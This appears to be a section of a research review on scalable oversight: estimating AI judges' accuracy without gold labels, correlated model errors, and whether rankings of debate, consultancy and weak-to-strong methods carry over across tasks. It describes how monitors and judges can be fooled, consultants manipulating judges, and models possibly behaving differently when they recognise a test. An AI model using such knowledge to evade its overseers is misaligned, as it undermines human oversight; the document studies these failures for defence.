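A supervisor with several models can also count how often they agree. Disagreement limits how accurate they can all be. Suppose two AI judges each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong in each of those 30 cases, so together they made at least 30 errors, and they can't both be more than 85% accurate.

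*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this principle. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether all the judges would meet it under any possible answer key. If no such key exists, at least one judge is below the minimum, though the alarm can't identify which one. If the judges agree on everything, the alarm stays silent, even if they are all wrong.

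The same reasoning applies to people. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) recommends it for answer keys that experts have compiled despite disagreeing. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, human experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If the questions have right answers, the experts' average accuracy was therefore at most about 90%.

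With three or more models and some assumptions, agreement can also give an actual estimate of accuracy. Take yes-or-no questions with as many yes answers as no answers, and three models with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃ whose errors are independent. The formula for agreement between a student and its labels also holds for two models, so models 1 and 2 agree at the rate

c₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which gives 2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

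There is one such equation for each pair, which makes three equations with three unknowns. Solving them for the first model gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2c₂₃ − 1)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If a₁ is model 1's accuracy, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8 and model 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3, and none of the three estimates requires gold labels.

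On yes-or-no questions, models with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% can agree with each other as often as models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, because two models that are usually wrong also usually agree. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) therefore assumes that more than half of the models do better than chance. Its method also works when yes and no answers are not equally common, and when models err more often on questions with one answer than on questions with the other.

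Jaffe and colleagues trace the problem back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. According to *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022), medical researchers solved the same problem when they had to rate diagnostic tests without a perfectly reliable one for comparison. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), Platanios, Poon and colleagues used both agreement between classifiers and logical rules, such as the rule that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four datasets, their estimates were within a few per cent of the true accuracies.

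All this depends on how independent the models' errors are. Suppose three models are each 80% accurate, but on 10% of the questions they share a misconception and are all wrong together. On the other questions their errors are independent. Each pair will agree about 82% of the time, and the formula will estimate each model's accuracy at 90%. The shared mistakes make the models seem more accurate than they are, just as the copier seemed more accurate because it reproduced its labellers' errors.

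Today's models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models from two companies both gave consistent wrong answers to 159 questions, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

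In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of AI judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. They made ten judges by running five open models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges. Three frontier judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. This is a problem for supervisors, because the models that could best judge a very capable student are also the ones whose agreement adds the least evidence.

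In one set of comparisons between two groups of answers, a statistical test that counted every judge's vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of cases, while a test that counted each question only once found one in 52%. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 was less accurate (91.5%) than the three frontier judges (93.3%).

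Using one model's answers as the answer key distorts scores much as a faulty human key does. Kim and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key and lowers the scores of more accurate models.

Agreement between models can still be a good guide to accuracy when their errors are scattered. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, some in more than one mode, on eye charts. Across these setups, agreement with the most common answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. On most charts, the most common answer was correct. On a chart where every symbol pointed right, the models' shared tendency to answer "right" would have made them look accurate for the wrong reason.

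Related methods use agreement in other ways but rely on similar assumptions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model, which predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. This measure can't detect a mistake that the second model would also have made. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of the models and the reliability of their judges together, so that unreliable judges count for less. They warn that collecting more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" if the method of combining judgements doesn't fit the data. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how many errors the judges share before relying on their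 votes.

Without gold labels, a contradiction between answers still proves that at least one is wrong, but finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the answers are right. Agreement between models is evidence only to the extent that they don't share mistakes, and researchers have so far needed gold labels to measure how much their mistakes overlap. A supervisor who relies on label-free estimates for a task nobody can check is assuming that the models' errors follow the same pattern there as on tasks people could check.

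## Do method rankings carry over from one checkable task to another?

Every source of labels covers only some kinds of task, and label-free tests rest on assumptions that researchers can check only where they already know the answers. A developer facing an uncheckable task would therefore have to choose an oversight method by its record on proxy tasks, which are checkable stand-ins for the real one. This choice assumes rank transfer, meaning that if method A beats method B on the proxy tasks, A will also beat B on the target. Nobody can test rank transfer on an uncheckable target, but researchers can test it between two checkable tasks. If it often fails there, it is a poor basis for the larger step to an uncheckable task.

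A method can keep its rank on a new task while its lead shrinks. In the study where nine AI agents developed weak-to-strong methods on chat data, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best human-tuned method. Anthropic reports that the same method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where its PGR was still about twice that of the human-tuned method. Its lead fell from 0.74 on chat to roughly 0.24 on code.

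If method rankings carry over from one task to another, that is enough for choosing between methods. Deciding whether the chosen method is good enough to rely on also requires an estimate of how well it will perform, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### Three tasks with three different winners

Burns and colleagues tried three main improvements on naive weak-to-strong training: the confidence term, bootstrapping through a chain of slightly larger models, and generative finetuning, which further trains the model on unlabeled text from the task before weak supervision starts.

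| Task | Best method | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Confidence term | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap in model size |
| Chess puzzles | Bootstrapping | Clear gains on chess, hardly any on the other tasks |
| Reward modelling | Generative finetuning | PGR rose by 10 to 20 points |

Burns and colleagues state that none of their methods works consistently in all settings. The ranking also changed within the language tasks, where the confidence term did slightly worse than naive training when student and supervisor were close in size and better only when the gap was larger.

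The pattern makes sense if each method fixes a different weakness. The confidence term discourages students from copying their supervisors' mistakes, which held large students back on the language tasks. Small steps in model size suit chess, where PGR was much higher when supervisor and student were similar in size, but not reward modelling, where PGR was low even then. Extra training on the text may have helped with reward modelling because the models' knowledge of which answers people prefer was hard to elicit.

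A developer who had only the language results would have chosen the confidence term for reward modelling and missed the method that worked best there. The size of the gain would have been an even worse guide, since it was 55 points on one task and 10 to 20 points on another with a different method.

Within one kind of task, the ranking looks more stable. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested weak-to-strong training on 21 language datasets using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Its researchers also tried other loss functions, several methods that read the model's internal activations, and training on labels from an equally strong model. Only the confidence term showed possible signs of a consistent improvement. This modestly supports the language result, since a different group using different models also found the confidence term most promising.

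### Debate compared with answering alone

Debate has had more trials across tasks than any other oversight method. The broadest trial, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used nine question sets, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and four models served as judges. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Each judge also answered the questions without help.

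Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it beat direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Reading questions, article hidden from the judge | Other text questions (science, maths, logic, common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than direct answering | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
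| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. On a ninth set, which combined text with images and which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

On the three reading sets, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, and they quoted passages from it that a program checked for accuracy. A judge who gets these quotations naturally does better than one who has to guess. Every judge did better still when it read the article itself, so the reading tasks mainly show that debate can pass on information. On the other text sets, debaters and judge saw the same question, so debate could help only by improving the judge's reasoning. The evidence that debate helped there is one result at p = 0.037 out of four judges,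 which isn't much. We also learn little about weak supervision from Gemini Pro 1.5 judging itself, because judge and debaters were the same model.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and the causes differed by task. On a set of logic problems, 11 of 12 failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. On the questions about common misconceptions, 6 of 12 failures involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. Training the judge in logic would probably help with the first set but not the second, and it could easily change which method does best on each.

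Later studies found the same dependence on the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' study of code and logic, debate helped some pairs of models but not others, even within code.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the questions and debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate:

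| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people and GPT-5.2 but not most other model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done worse after reading it, although that drop could be chance. If people and models really respond to debate differently, an experiment that uses a small model in place of a human supervisor could rank methods in the wrong order for humans.

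The human result is uncertain, however. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, and the starting accuracy was below 50%. A debate that only unsettled people into guessing would have raised it to 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, for which the final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain, since the final scores differ by 8.9 points with a standard error of about 7.6. Debate's lead looks larger when comparing gains, because its judges started ten points lower.

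### How the score changes the order

Two researchers can run the same methods on the same task and rank them differently because they score them differently. Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on all nine tasks when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also analysed the cases where the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on the reading tasks and about the same accuracy on the rest.

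When the consultant can choose which answer to defend, consultancy ranks higher than debate on overall accuracy, but debate ranks higher at catching a mistaken model, which is the point of oversight. The consultant picked the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, so a judge could have scored 88% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. When the stronger model had chosen wrongly, judges noticed far more often in debate than in consultancy.

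In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) designed a score to avoid this problem. They point out that a protocol in which the judge always trusts the AI's answer would beat any real oversight method on accuracy, because current models usually tell the truth. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

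Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run they tell the AI, which they call the agent, to argue for the true answer, and they record the probability p₁ that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer. The score is

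ASD = ln p₁ − ln p₂

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The ASD is 0 if the agent gains equally from truth and lies, as it does when the judge believes everything.

The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge ever gives a probability of 0, so for their experiments they used a version based on the Brier score:

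ASD = −[(1 − p₁)² + p₂²] + [p₁² + (1 − p₂)²]

Multiplying out the squares reduces this to 2(p₁ − p₂). It ranges from −2, when lies always win, to 2, when the truth always wins. The 0.8 and 0.6 in the example give 0.4.

The table shows results on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the agents were stronger models, some with a calculator.

| Protocol | ASD | Average p₁ − p₂ |
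|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

For the judge alone, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so an ASD of 1.24 means it gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. The best version of debate raised this to about 86%. A five-point gain on 100 questions is too small to settle the order of the top three protocols. Consultancy's last place is much clearer, and it agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result when they assigned the consultant's answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that conversing with the consultant makes the judge easy to manipulate, because a judge who read a single argument without asking questions did far better.

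ASD can be used to compare method rankings across tasks because it has a fixed range and applies to any protocol that ends with a judge's probability. The sizes of the gains still aren't comparable, since a method can add at most 0.1 on a task where the judge alone already scores 1.9. The published experiment covers only one dataset and one judge, so it doesn't test whether rankings carry over.

Researchers can't calculate ASD on an uncheckable task, because they need to know the correct answer to assign the false one. ASD also relies on current models to lie convincingly when told to, so a protocol may rank first partly because those models lie badly in its format.

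### Methods found on chat data

Wen and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which researchers fixed the methods before trying them on new kinds of task. The agents' best method on chat data also came first on maths and code. The runner-up reached a PGR of 0.75 on maths, but on code it did worse than the human-tuned method and, with a negative PGR, worse than using no method.

The runner-up depended heavily on the large model's answers before training, and these were much less accurate on code than on maths. The researchers could have found this cause of the failure beforehand by checking those answers against gold labels.

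The half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise, has a similar explanation. The method Wen and colleagues transferred to that model estimates how reliable each weak label is, combines the label with the large model's initial preference between the two answers, trains the student on the result and repeats. On Anthropic's production data, the initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues had asked for them only as a forced choice between A and B, and suspect that better questioning would help.

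The published accounts disagree about which method was tested on Sonnet 4 at production scale. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the research post gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If the post is right, the Sonnet 4 result is evidence about a weaker method, and nobody has run a production-scale test of the method that transferred to both maths and code.

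A ranking can also carry over because two datasets share a flaw. A method that exploits the flaw can rank first on both, just as the agents' shortcuts on maths and code still worked on harder questions. Rank transfer is therefore more convincing when the two tasks' questions and labels come from separate sources, such as proofs checked by Lean and blog posts labelled by their writers, than when the same team built both datasets in the same way.

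### Big differences transfer better than small ones

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also beat the untrained model on almost every test in Petri, an automated audit, and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original.

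Because these results compare a method with no method, they show that a good method stays useful, but not that the better of two good methods stays better. The study also had no weak supervisor, so it is indirect evidence about oversight methods. Anthropic adds that audits like Petri are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

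An appendix to the study comes closer to testing rank transfer. For two of the ten behaviours, the researchers took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and audited each 100 times. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
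| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle made the audited model much safer, but moving from the middle to the top made almost no difference. On deception, the middle method scored better than the top one, though by less than the margin of error. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Above the middle, higher benchmark scores may not reflect anything that matters to the audit, the small models may already be as safe as they can get, or safety may still be improving too slowly to detect with only four methods. Whichever explanation is right, the leaderboard separated bad methods from decent ones but couldn't reliably identify the best.

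In another experiment in the study, two strong methods swapped places in the audit from one task to the other. The researchers ran extra searches that accepted only ideas an AI judge considered novel. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the novel method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, compared with 23% for the method from the ordinary search, but it did worse in the audit. On power seeking, both closed 41% of the gap, and the novel method was much safer in the audit.

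The number of proxy tasks also mattered. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two unseen benchmarks, but 69.4% on another. In a larger trial on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), three teams each worked on one benchmark and trained 453 methods in total. Each team's best method did well on its own benchmark, but its average change on three unseen ones was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

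The method that performs best on one proxy task may therefore do no better than an untrained model on a closely related task. This doesn't always happen, since Wen and colleagues' best method did carry over from a single kind of data, but researchers can't rely on a single benchmark.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

None of these studies was designed to measure rank transfer among several oversight methods, but such a test is easy to describe. Researchers could include debate, consultancy and direct answering, along with a cooperative alternative to debate from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), in which the expert models look for the truth together instead of defending opposite answers. The test would then run as follows:

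1. **Fix the methods.** Researchers write down every prompt, training setting and stopping rule, or a rule for choosing them that needs no gold labels from the domain they will test on.
2. **Choose domains whose labels have different origins.** A proof checker, a chess engine, experiments run afterwards and recorded facts would do.
3. **Check that each ranking is repeatable.** They split each domain's questions into halves and rank the methods on both. If the halves disagree, the domain has too few questions to show anything about transfer.
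4. **Leave out one domain.** They average each method's rank over the other domains and use the result to predict the order in the domain they left out.
5. **Repeat for every domain** and count how many predictions were right.

With four methods there are six pairs, and each pair is either in the predicted order or not. Suppose the four methods ranked like this, with invented numbers:

| Method | Maths claims | Chess moves | Research outcomes | Blog authors |
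|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Consultancy | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct answering | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pairs predicted correctly from the other domains | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

On the three tasks other than the blog task, debate has the best average rank, followed by cooperation, consultancy and direct answering. On the blog task, direct answering ranks first and debate third, so the ranking from the other tasks correctly predicts the order of only two of the six pairs of methods. Over all four domains, such predictions are right for 15 of 24 pairs, compared with 12 expected from guessing.

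They also never identify the winner, but in three domains the predicted winner came second, perhaps by a fraction of a point. Researchers should also report the loss from following the prediction, which is the best method's score in the left-out domain minus the score of the method predicted from the other domains. This loss matters because a developer can tolerate a ranking that often confuses two nearly equal methods, but not one that sometimes recommends a method worse than no help.

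Four methods can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a random prediction gets the whole order right about 4% of the time, and one perfect match only just meets the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. With three methods, a random prediction is right 17% of the time, and with two methods, 50%. The leaderboard test by Chen and colleagues got all six pairs right for prompt injection and five of six for deception. A random order would get at least five pairs right 17% of the time. The four methods were also far apart on the leaderboard, which makes their order easier to predict than the order of four strong competitors.

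*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a similar question for AI systems, namely whether a small selection of a benchmark's tasks ranks agents in the same order as the whole benchmark. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The best way of selecting tasks kept the average correlation above 0.85, even on held-out agents and later periods. Random selections from one coding benchmark gave correlations from 0.70 to 0.98. Rankings should be stable within a single benchmark, so rankings of oversight methods will probably agree less across maths, chess and research.

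### What the existing studies can support

Some changes in ranking are only noise. With 128 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5.4 points, or somewhat less if both answer the same questions. If debate were truly three points better than direct answering everywhere, it would still come out behind on a given task nearly 30% of the time. Over nine tasks, that would produce two or three reversals without any real change in the order. Noise could partly explain the small differences between debate and direct answering in the study by Kenton and colleagues. It can't easily explain why three of the four judges gained from debate on the reading tasks and only one gained on the rest.

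Consistent results are also weaker evidence about other tasks than they seem. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the two were equally good. But at 95% confidence, debate could still lose on up to 28% of similar tasks. After three wins out of three, that upper limit would be 63%. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent random draws from the tasks a developer cares about. Real benchmarks resemble each other more than independent draws would, so the true uncertainty is larger.

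The evidence is good enough to discard a method that loses nearly everywhere, such as consultancy with an assigned answer, but too thin to choose between two strong methods. For strong methods, knowing why each one works may be more useful than knowing its average rank. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues' second-best method needed a student that was already fairly accurate. Both conditions predict where the ranking of methods will change, but checking either one requires a few gold labels from the new task.

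A direct test wouldn't be very expensive. At 550 judgements per method and domain, enough to detect a five-point difference, testing four methods in eight domains would take 17,600 judgements, or about 2,900 hours of people's time at ten minutes each. Model judges would be far cheaper, but the results from Carro and colleagues suggest that people and models can disagree about whether debate helps at all. Researchers would need to use human judges in at least some domains to find out whether the methods rank in the same order with human judges as with model judges.

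## Why might a method that wins on checkable tasks fail on uncheckable ones?

Suppose one oversight method came out ahead on every checkable task that anyone tried. A developer who wanted to use it on an uncheckable task would still need an argument for expecting it to win there too. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Method A beats method B on the proxy tasks, and the gold labels that show this are sound.
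2. The proxy tasks share with the target whatever makes A work better than B.
3. The stronger system in the experiment resembles the future one in how it came to know the answers and in how easily it can imitate its supervisor.
4. The supervisors in the experiment make the same kinds of mistake as the people who will supervise the target task.
5. The stronger system behaves the same way in the experiment as it will on the target, although a capable model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

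If all five premises hold, A should beat B on the target. Held-out labels and careful audits can support the first. The other four compare an experiment with a situation that nobody can score.

The conclusion can still hold when a premise is false. If the target is harder to supervise in a way that lowers both methods' scores by ten points, A still wins. The ranking can change only if some difference between proxy and target hurts A more than B, so critics of the argument need to show that a difference does this.

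### Checkable tasks are a selected sample

Researchers have to choose proxy tasks for which a person, a machine or an event can supply the right answer, so these tasks aren't a random sample of all the tasks they care about. Whatever makes the answer available may also make the task easier to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone doesn't make a task hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people nearly always get it right. The worrying cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a large and possibly dangerous one. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such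 judgements, because researchers can't deploy a dangerous system to see whether it does harm.

Gold labels exist for crisp tasks and for fuzzy tasks that people judge well, but almost by definition not for hard-to-supervise tasks. A method that wins on the first two kinds may fail on the third because some methods depend on the property that makes a task checkable. Methods like debate assume that a person can judge each small part of a question correctly. In a debate about a program, a judge can settle the dispute by working through one small input, as happened in the study by Elasky and colleagues. When the question is whether a safety assessment is sound, one of the small parts might be how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too. Breaking the question down still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but according to Bowkis and colleagues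 it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

Some invented numbers show how selection could reverse a ranking. Suppose debate beats direct answering by 15 points on tasks that break down into steps a judge can check, and loses by 5 points on all others. Suppose also that 80% of checkable tasks break down this way but only 20% of uncheckable ones do. Debate's average lead is then

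- 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 11 points on checkable tasks
- 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 point on uncheckable tasks

Debate wins on the proxy tasks and loses on the target tasks because the two sets contain different mixes of task types, even though its effect on each type is the same in both. Researchers could predict this by reporting results for each type separately, but they would need enough checkable tasks of the type on which debate does worse, and these are scarce.

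Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence that skill spreads from checkable tasks to ones where human ratings are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can tell good prose from bad, so developers can train on their ratings directly.

### How large the gap is

Developers' training methods probably widen the difference between checkable and uncheckable tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how much uncertainty about the answer remains. If the question alone determines the answer, or if extra information would settle it as a proof settles a mathematical claim, a program can reward a model without noise from subjective disagreement. Developers have no such reward to train on when no amount of extra information would settle the answer.

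The results so far fit this picture. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence on open-ended tasks is still limited, consisting mainly of the two agent-written papers that expert reviewers rejected.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, presents its latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none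 useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tests measure what models can do alone, without a weak supervisor, but they still bear on oversight methods. In the study of code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If today's models judge philosophical arguments worse than people do, their critiques would probably help a human judge little, and debate could win on code while adding nothing on philosophy. The gap may close as models improve. People scored both of METR's tasks, so somebody can still judge even these.

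### A proxy is only as good as the test behind it

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for training. The true task is what developers want a model to do, and the training proxy is a related task that is easier to score. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. A possible proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that gets good at the proxy may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help with the true task, or it may have learned only how the existing tests tend to come out. If those tests measure honesty badly, the proxy has the same flaw.

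To find out which of these happened, somebody would have to score the new experiments that the model designs, and that is the task people can't score reliably. So nobody can measure directly whether the skill carried over. The argument for training on a proxy rests on three claims, which Bowkis and colleagues separate in a footnote:

- Performance on the proxy is a reliable guide to performance on the true task.
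- It remains a reliable guide when the model moves from training to real use.
- Performance itself doesn't drop in that move.

They worry less about the second and third claims, partly because developers can keep training a model on data from real use. But this training helps only with work that somebody can score.

They see two ways to support the first claim. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could use oversight methods to score the true task. The second route is circular if the developer is trying to decide which oversight method to trust, because the evidence for each method comes from proxy tasks. That leaves prediction, which researchers can at least practise on checkable tasks.

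### When the student can imitate its supervisor

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways in which weak-to-strong experiments differ from the situation they are meant to represent, and both are relevant to the third premise. The first is imitation saliency, or how easily a student can work out what its supervisor would say. Future models will be good at predicting people, so a model trained on human judgements may learn to give the answer a person would give. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the largest copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did.

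Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which imitating the weak supervisor was trivial. They added a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its view.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

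The confidence term, which was by far the best method on the original language tasks, still came out ahead. But its lead shrank from about 0.6 to 0.04, less than the uncertainty of 0.108 on its own result, so a developer who chose it for its record would have gained almost nothing.

Real supervision will be less extreme, because a model has to infer what a person would say. To test how much this matters, the team also made sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but had errors on different questions. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were on random questions, because random errors have no pattern to learn. But when the errors were on the longest questions, students quickly learned the pattern and reproduced it.

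A simpler experiment separated the two effects. The researchers trained small classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the numbers in the representation and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every supervisor exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisors. When the labels instead had random errors at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the researchers combined the two kinds of error, the student removed the random errors and kept the others.

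Human mistakes are probably closer to the kind a model can learn to imitate, since people make them for reasons that show in their writing. Such mistakes would hurt methods that train directly on human labels more than methods that improve the labels first, such as debate or critique, so they could change which group does better. Among methods that train directly on human labels, they mostly seem to shrink the differences.

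### When the answers were in the training text

The second difference is pretraining leakage, meaning the models had probably already read questions much like the test questions. Knowledge beyond the human level won't appear in any text, so a model would hold it only implicitly, and drawing it out may be harder.

The image experiment with AlexNet tested this. Its students had learned from unlabeled photographs, using a method called DINO, so they had never seen an example of any classification task. The two students still recovered about 42% and 58% of the gap, so weak supervision can draw out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express.

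This result is useful, but it covers an easy case. Dogs and teapots look different, so a model that learns to organise photographs will probably separate them without labels, and AlexNet's guesses are only needed to name the groups. A model may not separate sound safety arguments from unsound ones by itself. The experiment also doesn't test imitation, because nothing in the students' training taught them to predict AlexNet.

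Wen and colleagues, who ran the test on blog authors, also tried their method on a meaning of "better" that the model had no way to know. They made pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method, which looks for a set of labels that fit together, did no better than guessing. Human values on an unfamiliar question could be just as hard for a model to guess, and there would be no answer key to reveal the failure.

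Leakage could also change which method wins. Burns and colleagues suspect, but hadn't tested, that it helps prompting, in which the model gets a few examples along with the question, more than it helps further training. With their largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat naive training. If they're right, prompting did well partly because the questions were familiar, and it would fall behind on problems unlike anything in the training text.

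### People who expect the model to be right

The fourth premise concerns the supervisors. A small model labels data for a larger one without access to the larger model's answers, and the larger model's reputation doesn't affect those labels. People who supervise a famous and very capable system will know its reputation, and they may expect its answers to be right before reading them.

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and colleagues, measures the effect of such expectations. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants first answered alone and then questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

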